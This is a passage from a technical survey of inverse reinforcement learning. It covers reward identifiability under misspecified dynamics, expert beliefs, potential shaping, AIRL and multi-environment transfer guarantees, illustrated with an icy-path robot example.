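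When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust version sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one, because it was designed to handle mistakes that were not there. Setting 1 − α too low brought back the steady decline of the standard method, and setting it too high reduced performance slightly. The main comparison used the best of four values of α, which a learner in the field could not pick out because it has no true reward to score them with. Viano and colleagues advise setting α from a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics, so the method is most useful to someone who already knows roughly how wrong the model is.

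### Whether the reward itself is right

A policy can perform well in the learner's environment even if the reward behind it is wrong. For example, the robot that knew nothing about ice still copied the operator perfectly. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked when a learner with wrong assumptions is still guaranteed to infer a correct reward. They counted a reward as correct if it has the same optimal policies as the true one.

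Their answer uses rewards that depend on where an action leads. So far, the learner has known that the ditch is 10 worse than the depot. Suppose instead that it must infer the reward for each outcome of crossing the ice. The table compares three possibilities.

| Reward for slipping | Reward for crossing safely | Average at p = 0.5 | Average at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | −5 | −2 |
| 0 | −10 | −5 | −8 |
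| −1,000 | 990 | −5 | 592 |

An operator who believes that p is 0.5 makes the same choices under all three, because only the average matters. At p = 0.2, the averages differ greatly. Adjusting the two rewards together can keep the average at −5 for p = 0.5 while giving it any value for p = 0.2. Skalse and Abate call this change S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state.

Their theorem covers any rule for turning rewards into behaviour, as long as the rule ignores such redistributions. Strictly optimal and soft-optimal experts both follow such rules, since they care about averages. If the learner uses such a rule but assumes transition probabilities that differ at all from those behind the expert's behaviour, it is not guaranteed to find a reward with the right optimal policies.

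Skalse and Abate cautioned straight after the theorem that it requires the learned reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward, so a reward that gets one unimportant choice slightly wrong fails. They presumed that a nearly correct model would lead to similar optimal policies, but left the question for later work.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced their earlier yes-or-no test with a distance between rewards, which is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated rewards are typically 0.5 apart. They proved that if the assumed transition probabilities are even slightly wrong for a single action, the distance between the learned reward and the true one is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. This holds whichever environment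 they use to compare the rewards.

Their illustration is a grid in which an agent that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other three moves are slippery in the same way. Compare two rewards:

- One pays 1 for any move with a rightward component and −1 for any move with a leftward component.
- The other pays −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left.

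On the slippery grid, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down, so observing behaviour there cannot distinguish them. On a grid where every move goes straight, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

### Wrong discount factors

Skalse and Abate proved the same result for the discount factor γ in any environment where actions affect what happens. This holds because a reward can move from one step to the next without affecting behaviour if its size changes to compensate for discounting.

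Suppose the long path has a halfway point, and we add 90 to the reward for reaching it and subtract 100 from the reward for the final leg. At γ = 0.9, the changes cancel, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, and the operator behaves as before. At γ = 0.95, they make the long path 5 worse. A learner with the wrong discount factor cannot rule out rewards that include such changes. This matters in practice because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily and have little way of checking which value a person used.

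Learning from several experts can help. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, consider experts who share a reward but discount the future differently, such as doctors who differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. If the learner assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward explains all the experts, which reveals the mistake, or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may not be the true one. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward that explained all the experts, so the learner could often identify both the discount factors and the reward.

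The same check works for transition probabilities. A learner that assumes no ice infers a detour penalty of −2.197 at the icy fork and 2.803 at the second, ice-free fork. The contradiction shows that the learner has made a wrong assumption, which could be about the slip probability or about the two detours being equally unpleasant.

### How the results fit together

Viano and colleagues show that a small mismatch can reduce the learner's performance by only a limited amount, while Skalse and Abate show that it can leave the learned reward entirely wrong. Both are correct because the learner's performance and the accuracy of the reward are different measures.

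Suppose the rewards for the two outcomes of crossing the ice must lie between −10 and 10, and the long path is worth 0. One candidate reward gives −10 for slipping and 10 for crossing safely, and another gives the reverse. An operator who believes that p is 0.5 is indifferent between the paths under either reward. At p = 0.49, crossing is worth 0.2 under one reward and −0.2 under the other, so the two rank the paths in opposite orders. The distance between the rewards is then 1, the largest possible, but a robot that uses the wrong one loses only 0.2 per trip on average.

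Skalse and Abate's distance measures a loss relative to the difference between the best and worst policies, so a reversed preference counts in full however weak it is. The bound of Viano and colleagues measures the absolute loss of reward, with a fixed limit on the size of the reward, and only in the environment where the learner trains. The absolute loss is more useful to somebody who wants a robot to work in that environment, but somebody who wants to know what the operator cares about has more reason to worry about the distance. After a thaw, confusing the same two rewards reduces the reward by 10 on each trip.

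The 2024 result is also a worst-case result, so a single pair of confusable rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. Another theorem in the paper shows that, under the same distance, soft-optimal IRL has no guarantee against small errors in the observed policy either. An operator who takes the long path on 50.1 per cent of trips has the opposite preference from one who takes it on 49.9 per cent, and no realistic amount of data would separate them. This standard is so demanding that IRL would fail it with any finite set of demonstrations, even if the environment model were perfect.

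Prior knowledge about the reward can reduce the error that a wrong model causes. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if the learner can exclude some rewards in advance. When the learner knew the ditch penalty and had to infer only the detour cost, an error of 0.01 in p changed c by just 0.1. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action also rules out redistribution between outcomes, but the learner can still confuse rewards that differ by potential shaping. This shaping adds a discounted difference of state values, and the confusion remains because the average of that difference depends on the transition probabilities.

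### Experts with mistaken beliefs

So far, only the learner has been wrong about the environment. Now suppose the ice makes the robot slip on one crossing in five, but the operator believes it slips on one in two. The learner correctly measures the slip probability as 0.2, but infers a detour cost of −0.197 when the true cost is 2.803. The learner needs the operator's estimate of 0.5 to infer the reward, and the true probability of 0.2 to plan a route.

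Other imperfections in an expert do less harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, considers experts who act on a reward slightly different from their true one, or choose with more or less randomness than the learner assumes. It finds that the learned reward then transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour. This result holds only if a single reward, close to the true one, explains the expert's choices in every environment. A false belief about the ice breaks this condition because it distorts the operator's choices on the ice but not on a dry road.

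Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to infer what a person believes about the dynamics. They cite evidence that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects move. Such a person can steer sensibly given their beliefs and still miss the target. Standard IRL would treat the miss as random noise or as a preference for wherever the person ended up.

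Their method relies on tasks in which the learner already knows what the person wants:

1. Record the person's actions on several tasks with known rewards.
2. Guess what the person thinks each action does, and calculate the value of each action under that guess.
3. Use the soft-optimal formula to find how probable the recorded actions would be, and adjust the guess to make them more probable.
4. Use the inferred beliefs in place of the real dynamics when running IRL on new tasks.

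Reddy and colleagues infer these beliefs by fitting the action values and the believed dynamics together, penalizing any inconsistency between them. The learner cannot find the beliefs by fitting a model to the observed transitions, because the transitions show what really happened.

One training task is not enough to infer what a person believes their actions do. If the person is trying to reach a depot, the learner can explain any action by supposing that the person thinks it leads straight there. Training on tasks with different goals rules out this explanation, because the same beliefs have to explain the person's actions in every task. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the person believes each action has the real effect of some available action, as when somebody confuses two buttons. This helped in their simulations too.

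In tests on simulated users in a grid world, maximum causal entropy IRL failed to find the users' rewards when it assumed that they knew the real dynamics, but found accurate ones when it used their inferred beliefs. A study with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, tested a different use of the method. The inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The software then helped players by working out where they thought each action would take them and choosing an action that actually led there. This is good evidence that people's false beliefs can be systematic enough to model, but weaker evidence about learning rewards from real people, which the study did not test.

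The method also assumes that beliefs stay the same. This is reasonable for a person who has practised with a machine and still finds it unintuitive, but an operator who sees most crossings end safely may gradually become less afraid of the ice.

### Telling a false belief from an unusual preference

Two explanations fit an operator who takes the long path on 90 per cent of trips when the real slip probability is 0.2. The operator may wrongly believe the slip probability is 0.5 and dislike the detour, with c = 2.803. Or the operator may know the true probability and slightly enjoy the detour, with c = −0.197. The table gives the share of long-path trips that each explanation predicts in four situations.

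| Situation | False belief | Unusual preference |
|---|---|---|
| More trips at the same fork | 90% | 90% |
| A fork with the same detour and no ice | 5.7% | 54.9% |
| The operator learns that p is really 0.2 | 30.9% | 90% |
| A task in which the detour costs exactly 3 and the operator's own tastes don't count | 88.1% | 26.9% |

The learner would gain no new information from another thousand trips at the same fork. Skalse and Abate cite a more general 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that a learner cannot infer both a person's reward and a model of how the person acts on it from a single dataset, even if it prefers simple explanations. The data has to vary in a way that affects beliefs and preferences differently.

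Each of the other three situations provides such data, but only under an extra assumption. The dry fork helps if the operator dislikes both detours equally. Telling the operator the true slip probability helps if they believe it. The last situation is an example of Reddy and colleagues' known tasks, and it helps if the operator pursues the goal they were given.

A learner can also try to learn directly from examples, without a theory of why people make mistakes. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict rewards from behaviour, using many examples for which they know the true reward. The model came close to the best possible score on an earlier benchmark of flawed behaviour. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. The approach requires new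 behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples. If those examples came from operators who feared the ice, the model would infer the wrong reward for an operator who understood the ice.

Beliefs matter in the same way when a person rates a robot's behaviour instead of demonstrating it. An evaluator who sees only that the robot arrived late has to guess whether it took the long path or climbed out of a ditch. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents such guesses as probabilities over the sequences of events that the evaluator thinks could have produced what they saw. A learner given these probabilities could treat a low rating as a judgement of what the evaluator thought had happened, even if the robot had taken the long path.

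## When a learned reward still works under different dynamics

A learner whose environment model is exactly right can still infer a reward that fails in another environment. Suppose the operator gives demonstrations while the slip probability p is 0.5, and salting the icy path then lowers p to 0.1. The learner knows both values of p. With the true reward, a soft-optimal robot would now take the long path on 14 per cent of trips instead of 90 per cent. A robot using the learned reward will do the same only if the learner has picked a suitable reward from the many that fit the demonstrations.

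Most of the earlier calculations took as given that the depot was worth 10 more than the ditch. Now the learner has to infer this difference, m, as well as the detour cost c. The log odds of taking the long path are mp − c, so the demonstrations give one equation, 0.5m − c = 2.197, for two unknowns.

### Potential shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change a reward without changing the best behaviour. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward r(s, a, s′) with

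r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential shaping changes a reward by adding the discounted potential of each state the agent enters and subtracting the potential of each state it leaves. The amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it one step later. Over a whole trip, only the potential of the starting state is left, and the agent's actions don't affect it. Potential shaping can speed up learning, for example if states nearer the goal have higher potentials.

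Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* why shaping is a problem for IRL. Demonstrations show only behaviour, so a learner generally cannot tell the true reward from a shaped version of it.

The formula above is harmless when the environment changes, because the agent's reward depends on the state it actually reaches. Problems arise when the learned reward depends only on the state and the action, because the learner then has to replace Φ(s′) with its average over the possible next states, Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′). This makes the source environment's transition probabilities part of the reward.

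In the robot example, the learner can move some of the ditch penalty to the decision to cross the ice. When p is 0.5, half the crossings end in the ditch, so for each point the learner takes off the ditch penalty, it adds a half-point penalty to every crossing. All the rewards in the table explain the operator's demonstrations equally well.

| Ditch penalty | Charge for each crossing | Long path at p = 0.5 | Long path at p = 0.1 |
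|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (true) | 0 | 90% | 14% |
| 6 | 2 | 90% | 45% |
| 0 | 5 | 90% | 90% |
| −10 | 10 | 90% | 99.8% |

After the ice is salted, the robot still receives the full penalty for each crossing, although it now rarely slips. In the third row, the whole penalty has moved to the crossing, so the robot behaves as it would with the log-policy reward, which does not take the environment into account. In the last row, the ditch has a positive reward, but the robot avoids the ice because crossing carries a penalty of 10 and the robot is now unlikely to slip into the ditch.

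### Restricting the reward to states

The penalty for crossing depends on the action, so a learner limited to state-only rewards cannot represent it. Fu and colleagues based adversarial IRL (AIRL) on this idea.

AIRL works like GAIL, but it produces a lasting reward because its classifier includes the learner's own policy π:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / [exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s)].

Because π is known, training the classifier adjusts only f. When the learner's policy matches the expert's, D should be 0.5, as in GAIL, but this requires exp(f) to equal π(a | s). As a result, f still encodes the expert's preferences after training ends.

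If f could be any function of the state and action, it would equal log π(a | s), the log-policy reward again. Fu and colleagues call this reward heavily entangled with the dynamics, and they prevent it by splitting f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the reward the learner keeps after training, and h is a potential it discards. For a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1, log π(a | s) is the value of the action minus the value of the state. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, this difference equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). This has the same form as the expression containing g and h, and under suitable conditions g equals the true reward and h equals the value function, each up to a constant.

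The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record the trips.
2. Train the classifier to tell these trips from the expert's, by adjusting g and h.
3. Improve the policy using log D − log(1 − D) as its reward. This equals f − log π(a | s), so the policy earns f plus a bonus for randomness.
4. Return to step 1. At the end, keep g as the learned reward.

### Conditions on the source environment

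A state-only reward can still contain unwanted shaping in some environments. For example, suppose a robot on a chessboard must move to a neighbouring square at every step, so it alternates between black and white. With γ = 0.9, 0.9 is added to the reward of every black square and 1 is subtracted from that of every white square. If the robot starts on black, each gain of 0.9 is cancelled by the discounted loss of 0.9 × 1 on the next step, so the total change is zero. If it starts on white, the total change is always −1. Neither total depends on the route, so the added rewards don't change the robot's behaviour. But in a target environment where the robot can stand still, it could collect an extra 0.9 at every step by staying on a black square.

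Fu and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition they call decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition requires every pair of states to be linked. The chessboard fails because each move takes the robot to a square of the other colour, so no black square is linked to a white one. Letting the robot stand still in the source environment would link the two colours.

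They argue that, under this condition, a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour equals the true reward up to a constant, provided that the true reward also depends only on the state. The learned reward then works under any dynamics. They also give a converse, that a learned reward can be right under all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone.

Cao and colleagues found that decomposability can be too weak when outcomes are uncertain. In the robot example, suppose the long path has a halfway point, so that the learner can treat the detour cost as the reward of a state. The fork can lead to the halfway point, the depot or the ditch, so all three are linked. But the operator's choice depends only on how the halfway point compares with an average of the other two, so any m and c with 0.5m − c = 2.197 will fit, even though the reward now depends only on states.

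Cao and colleagues therefore also require that either every action has a certain outcome, or each state offers at least as many actions as possible next states, with linearly independent transition probabilities. Linear independence means that no action's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. Under this condition, a state-only reward is identifiable if and only if all the states are linked. The fork fails this condition because it has two actions and three possible next states.

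### The maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions, where only one state gave a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and the version whose reward could also depend on actions recovered a shaped one. Under new transition probabilities, the state-only reward produced optimal behaviour, while the action-dependent reward produced behaviour only slightly better than random.

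In the second test, a simulated point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The way round the wall was on the left during training and on the right during testing. AIRL with a state-only reward was the only method that reached the goal consistently in the changed maze. The action-dependent rewards encouraged the point to follow its old route, which was now blocked. GAIL's policy, carried over unchanged, scored −29.9, where higher is better. An adversarial version of guided cost learning, which works on whole trajectories rather than single steps, scored about −40 with a state-action reward and −42 with a state-only reward.

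The third test changed the agent's body. A four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives the average scores over five runs.

| What the ant used after losing its front legs | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| State-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from adversarial guided cost learning | −43.4 |
| Action-dependent reward from adversarial guided cost learning | −44.8 |
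| GAIL's policy, unchanged | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl forward on its hind legs. Apart from training on the true reward, no other method in the table got it moving forward. This is good evidence that a reward can still work after a change that makes a copied policy useless. But the AIRL ant earned only 41 per cent as much as an ant trained on the true reward, so Fu and colleagues' description of the transfer results as "optimal or near-optimal" is too generous here. The poor result for the other state-only reward also shows that restricting the reward to states is not enough if the method has trouble learning the original task.

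In the AIRL benchmarks where the environment stayed the same, restricting the reward to states lowered the score on the half-cheetah. State-only AIRL scored 891.9, compared with 1,839.8 for the action-dependent version and 1,811.2 for the expert. On the swimmer, the two versions scored almost the same. This may be because a reward that depends only on states cannot directly penalize the effort of an action, and that penalty may matter more for some bodies than others.

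*oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL to policies built from longer sub-behaviours, and describes adversarial methods as having had only "some success" in separating rewards from dynamics. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also builds on AIRL, but lets the reward depend on actions and bases the potential on empowerment, which measures how much influence the agent has over what happens next. This gives the learner a rule for choosing among shaped rewards. But in a classifier like AIRL's, an action-dependent reward would be the true one only if the potential matched the expert's value function up to a constant, and an expert does not necessarily value states by how much influence they offer.

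### What a state-only reward costs the robot

In the version of the robot example where the long path has no separate halfway state, the detour penalty c belongs to an action. A state-only reward cannot include it, so c must be 0. The equation 0.5m − c = 2.197 then gives m = 4.39, although the true difference in reward between the depot and the ditch is 10. Because the learned reward cannot represent the operator's dislike of the detour, it accounts for their tolerance of slips by making the ditch less bad.

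| Slip probability | Long path with the true reward | Long path with the state-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 61% |
| 0 | 5.7% | 50% |

At p = 0.1, the state-only reward does better than the log-policy reward's 90 per cent but is still far from right. A robot that strictly maximises the state-only reward would do worse, because that reward includes a small risk on the ice but no penalty for the long path. The robot would take the long path every time and lose 1.8 points of true reward on each trip.

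Sometimes the data can show that the reward can't depend on the state alone. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward exists for an observed policy only if a set of equations has a solution, with one equation for each action in each state but only one unknown for each state. For a single fork with two actions, the equations always have a solution. If the learner also watches the operator at a second fork with the same detour and no ice, the state-only reward predicts the long path on half the trips, but the operator takes it on 5.7 per cent. No state-only reward fits both forks, so the reward must also depend on the actions.

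### Watching the expert in two environments

If the reward has to depend on actions, the learner can instead watch the expert under different dynamics. Suppose the operator takes the long path on 90 per cent of trips when p is 0.5, and on 14.15 per cent after the salting, when p is 0.1. The learner now has two equations:

0.5m − c = 2.197

0.1m − c = −1.803

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.4m = 4, so m = 10 and c = 2.803. Both values are correct, and the learner needed no prior knowledge of the ditch or the detour. The second environment also rules out the shaped rewards. Moving one point of the ditch penalty to the crossing means adding a penalty of 0.5 there when p is 0.5 but only 0.1 when p is 0.1, so no single added penalty reproduces the operator's behaviour in both environments.

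Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Two soft-optimal experts share a reward but have different transition probabilities, P and P̃, or different discount factors, γ and γ̃. The two environments are "value-distinguishing" if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. Each side is a shaping change that would go unnoticed in one of the environments. The condition therefore means that the only change that goes unnoticed in both is adding the same number to every reward, which makes no difference to an agent whose task never ends.

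When the condition holds, either exactly one reward explains both experts, up to a constant, or none does. The proof uses the general formula that expresses any reward fitting a soft-optimal policy in terms of the expert's value function. Since the two experts have the same reward, the learner can set the two expressions equal and solve for the value functions. If there is no solution, at least one of the learner's assumptions must be wrong.

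Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run easily. Put the coefficients of w and w̃ into a matrix with one row for each state and action. It has 2n columns, where n is the number of states:

rank [ I − γ₁T₁ | I − γ₂T₂ ] = 2n − 1.

T₁ and T₂ are the transition tables of the two environments, with the blocks for the different actions stacked vertically. The rank is the largest number of linearly independent columns. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. The rank can't reach 2n because the constant can't be determined from behaviour.

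They tested the condition on 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 in every pair. The condition also held for two versions of a grid with 100 squares, where a move went to a random neighbouring square with probability 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other. The recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant.

Changing only the discount factor can also work. Rolland and colleagues show that the condition on the environment is then the same as Cao and colleagues' condition for identifying a state-only reward from one expert. It requires actions that differ enough in where they lead.

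### When identifying the whole reward is impossible

Some parts of a reward never affect behaviour. Suppose the state includes whether the sun is shining, and the operator likes sunshine. The robot can't affect the weather, so this preference never influences its choices. Rolland and colleagues call such a variable exogenous, and prove that when the state includes one, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. They give weather, customer demand and stock prices as common examples.

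A learner doesn't need to know parts of the reward that its actions can't affect, such as how much a robot's operator likes sunshine when the robot can't control the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore also show that two source environments are enough for a particular target environment exactly when watching a third expert in the target would not narrow down the reward any further. In that case, any reward that explains the first two experts gives optimal behaviour in the target. Otherwise, at least one of those rewards gives worse behaviour there. The learner can check this in advance by comparing the ranks of two matrices, which requires the target's transition probabilities but no demonstrations from it.

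One of their tests used a grid with changing wind, which pushed the agent an extra square. The state included the wind's direction, giving 400 states. Adding experts, each facing a different mix of winds, narrowed down the reward until there were four experts, and adding more had no further effect. The reward was still not fully identified, but it was good enough to train an optimal policy for any other mix of winds.

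A second test modelled a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With two source environments, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. The rewards that fitted both environments still worked in a third, where productivity was much more volatile. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the learner could identify it exactly. Correct prior knowledge about the form of the reward can therefore make up for a lack of variety in the environments. In the robot example, the incorrect assumption that c is 0 also gave a unique answer, but it was the wrong one.

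### Why two slightly different environments are not enough

In theory, any difference between two slip probabilities is enough to determine m and c, but with a limited number of trips, a small difference is nearly useless. In the table, the learner watches 100 trips at p = 0.5 and 100 at a second slip probability. The standard errors come from random variation in how often the operator takes each path.

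| Second slip probability | Operator takes the long path | Standard error of m (true value 10) | Standard error of c (true value 2.803) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.2% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | 84.5% | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| 0.49 | 89.1% | 46 | 23 |

The learner would need about 180,000 trips in each environment to estimate m as precisely with the pair 0.5 and 0.49 as with the pair 0.5 and 0.1.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a more extreme example with two states, in which the expert earns 1 for each step spent in the second state. In one source environment, the expert's actions have no effect on the next state. In the other, one action in one state changes the probability of the next state by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but the experts have so little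 influence that their behaviour reveals almost nothing about their reward, and a reward with the opposite sign explains it nearly as well. In a third environment, where actions have deterministic outcomes, a policy trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.81, on a scale where staying in the second state forever earns 10.

### Principal angles

A rank is a whole number, so it can't measure how close a pair of environments is to failing the test. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with an angle. For the robot, if we plot m on the horizontal axis and c on the vertical axis, the rewards that explain the operator at p = 0.5 form the line c = 0.5m − 2.197, and those that explain the operator at p = 0.1 form the line c = 0.1m + 1.803. The two lines cross at the true reward.

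With limited data, each line widens into a band. If the lines cross at a wide angle, the bands overlap in a small patch around the true reward. If the lines are almost parallel, the overlap is long and thin and includes rewards far from the true one. The two lines here cross at about 21 degrees. With slip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.49, the angle would be less than half a degree.

In a larger problem, each line becomes a flat space containing all the shaping changes that can't be detected in that environment, with one dimension per state. Principal angles measure the angles between two such spaces. The smallest is the angle between the two closest directions, one from each space. The next is the angle between the closest pair at right angles to those already chosen, and so on. The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward can't be detected in either environment.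 The second-smallest angle, θ₂, therefore determines how well the reward can be identified from the two environments. It is above zero exactly when Rolland and colleagues' rank condition holds.

### Guarantees for distant and nearby targets

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if optimising it in any of them loses at most ε by the expert's true reward. Their first guarantee is for a learner with two source environments. Suppose each expert's behaviour is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. Then the reward is ε-transferable to every environment with the same states and actions, where

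ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂ / 2)].

The constants η and σ depend on the size of the problem, the discount factor, and the form and amount of randomness in the expert's choices. For small angles, halving θ₂ makes the possible loss about four times as large. If θ₂ falls from 90 degrees to 10, the learner needs an ε̂ 66 times smaller for the same guarantee. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give an algorithm for finding such a reward. The number of demonstrations it needs grows with 1/ε̂², so the narrower angle would require over 4,000 times as many.

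The guarantee shows what matters, but its constants are too large to use in planning a real experiment. With γ = 0.9, four actions, rewards of at most 1 and λ = 1, two of the factors in the bound for a soft-optimal expert multiply to about 8 × 10¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and point out that they cover the worst case.

The other guarantee needs only one source environment, but it covers only targets that are close to it. The possible loss is at most

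(2 / η) × max[2ε̂ / σ, B² sin²(θ_max)],

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the source and the target, and B is the largest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers possible. More demonstrations reduce the first term in the brackets but not the second, which reflects the shaping that a single environment can't reveal.

The robot example shows both influences. Suppose the learner has perfect data at p = 0.5 and m is known to lie between 0 and 20. If p is 0.45 in the target environment, the rewards consistent with the data predict that the robot takes the long path on 77 to 90 per cent of trips, and the true figure is 84.5. If p is 0.1 there, they predict anything from 0.3 to 90 per cent. A narrower range for m would improve both predictions.

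The guarantee may mean little unless the target is very close. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that sin(θ_max) is at most γ / (1 − γ) × √(n / k) times the spectral norm (a standard measure of matrix size) of the difference between the two transition tables, where n is the number of states and k the number of actions. For a grid with 25 squares, four moves and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 22.5. Once the norm exceeds about 0.04, the bound no longer rules out a 90-degree angle, although the actual angle may be much smaller.

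Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the two-environment result on a windy grid. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength, with the chance of being pushed on each move ranging from 1 to 100 per cent. The learner received between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each expert. Stronger winds made the environments more different and increased θ₂. The learned reward was then closer to the true one and worked better in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but with the effects of the actions swapped. The experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect in a small simulated problem. It does not test how well the guarantee works for real demonstrations, which they leave to future work.

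### What the two-environment results assume

These results depend on an expert who is soft-optimal or whose choices are random in a similar way. A strictly optimal operator would take the long path whenever p is above c / m, which is 0.28 with the true reward. Watching this operator at p = 0.5 and p = 0.1 would show only that c / m is between 0.1 and 0.5. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound also gets worse as the expert becomes less random, because actions the expert almost never takes reveal little about their values. Their results allow for slightly suboptimal experts, but with an extra error term. Rolland and colleagues accept that people do not follow the idealised model, though their results cover more kinds of random choice than the soft-optimal formula.

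The expert must also have the same reward in both environments, and the learner must know how random the expert's choices are. The learner needs the right discount factors too, although Yao and colleagues point out that these are usually unknown. The transition probabilities must be accurate, because a small error can change the rank of a matrix. When the probabilities are estimated, Rolland and colleagues require the matrix to pass the test by a margin that grows as the estimates become less accurate.

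Finally, the expert has to understand both environments. Suppose the operator knows that p was 0.5 before the salting but believes that it has fallen only to 0.3, when it is really 0.1. The operator then takes the long path on 55 per cent of trips after the salting. The learner, using the correct value of 0.1, solves its two equations and finds m = 5 and c = 0.303. Both numbers are wrong, but the learner cannot detect this, because two equations with two unknowns nearly always have a solution. A third environment could expose the error. On a completely dry path, the learner would predict the long path on 42 per cent of trips, but an operator who could see that the path was dry would take it on only 5.7 per cent.

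## Choosing training environments and testing a reward

An expert's time is usually expensive, but the environment can be easy to change. Someone can salt an icy path or move an obstacle in minutes. Because a learner can infer far more about a reward from demonstrations in two very different environments than in two similar ones, it makes sense to let the learner choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration.

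### Experiments chosen by the learner

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that can request demonstrations under any dynamics it likes. No experiment can reveal the units of a reward, because multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant never changes what a strictly optimal expert does. But Amin and Singh show that well-chosen experiments can settle everything else about a reward that depends only on the state. Their procedure is as follows:

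1. Pair up the states, and let the expert either stay in one state of each pair or move to the other. The choice shows which state is better. Repeat with the winners to find the best state of all, and with the losers to find the worst.
2. In every other state, let the expert choose between staying there and taking a gamble. The gamble leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise.
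3. Raise α if the expert gambles and lower it if the expert stays, halving the range of possible values each time.

The value of α at which the expert switches gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. Each experiment tests all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, the learner needs about 27 experiments.

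The icy path is a gamble of this kind. A strictly optimal operator takes the long path whenever the slip probability p is above c / m, the detour cost divided by the ditch penalty. With the true reward, c / m is 0.28, so the learner would see the operator take the long path at p = 0.5 and the short path at p = 0.25, and could keep halving the remaining range. Seven trips determine c / m to within 0.01. However, a single careless choice by the operator would permanently send the search into the wrong half of the range.

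Few learners can build any environment they like. For a learner with a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule, which picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards. They prove that this rule comes close to the best possible strategy if it can run more experiments than that strategy by a logarithmic factor. They tested the rule in simulated mazes with 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With demonstrations in a single maze, the largest error in the learned reward for any square was above 5, even for the best maze and settings they tried. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random rules.

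### Choosing the environment where a mistake would cost most

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a learner should ignore uncertainty that would never affect its behaviour. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards and picks the environment T that solves

max over T, min over π: E[V\*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)].

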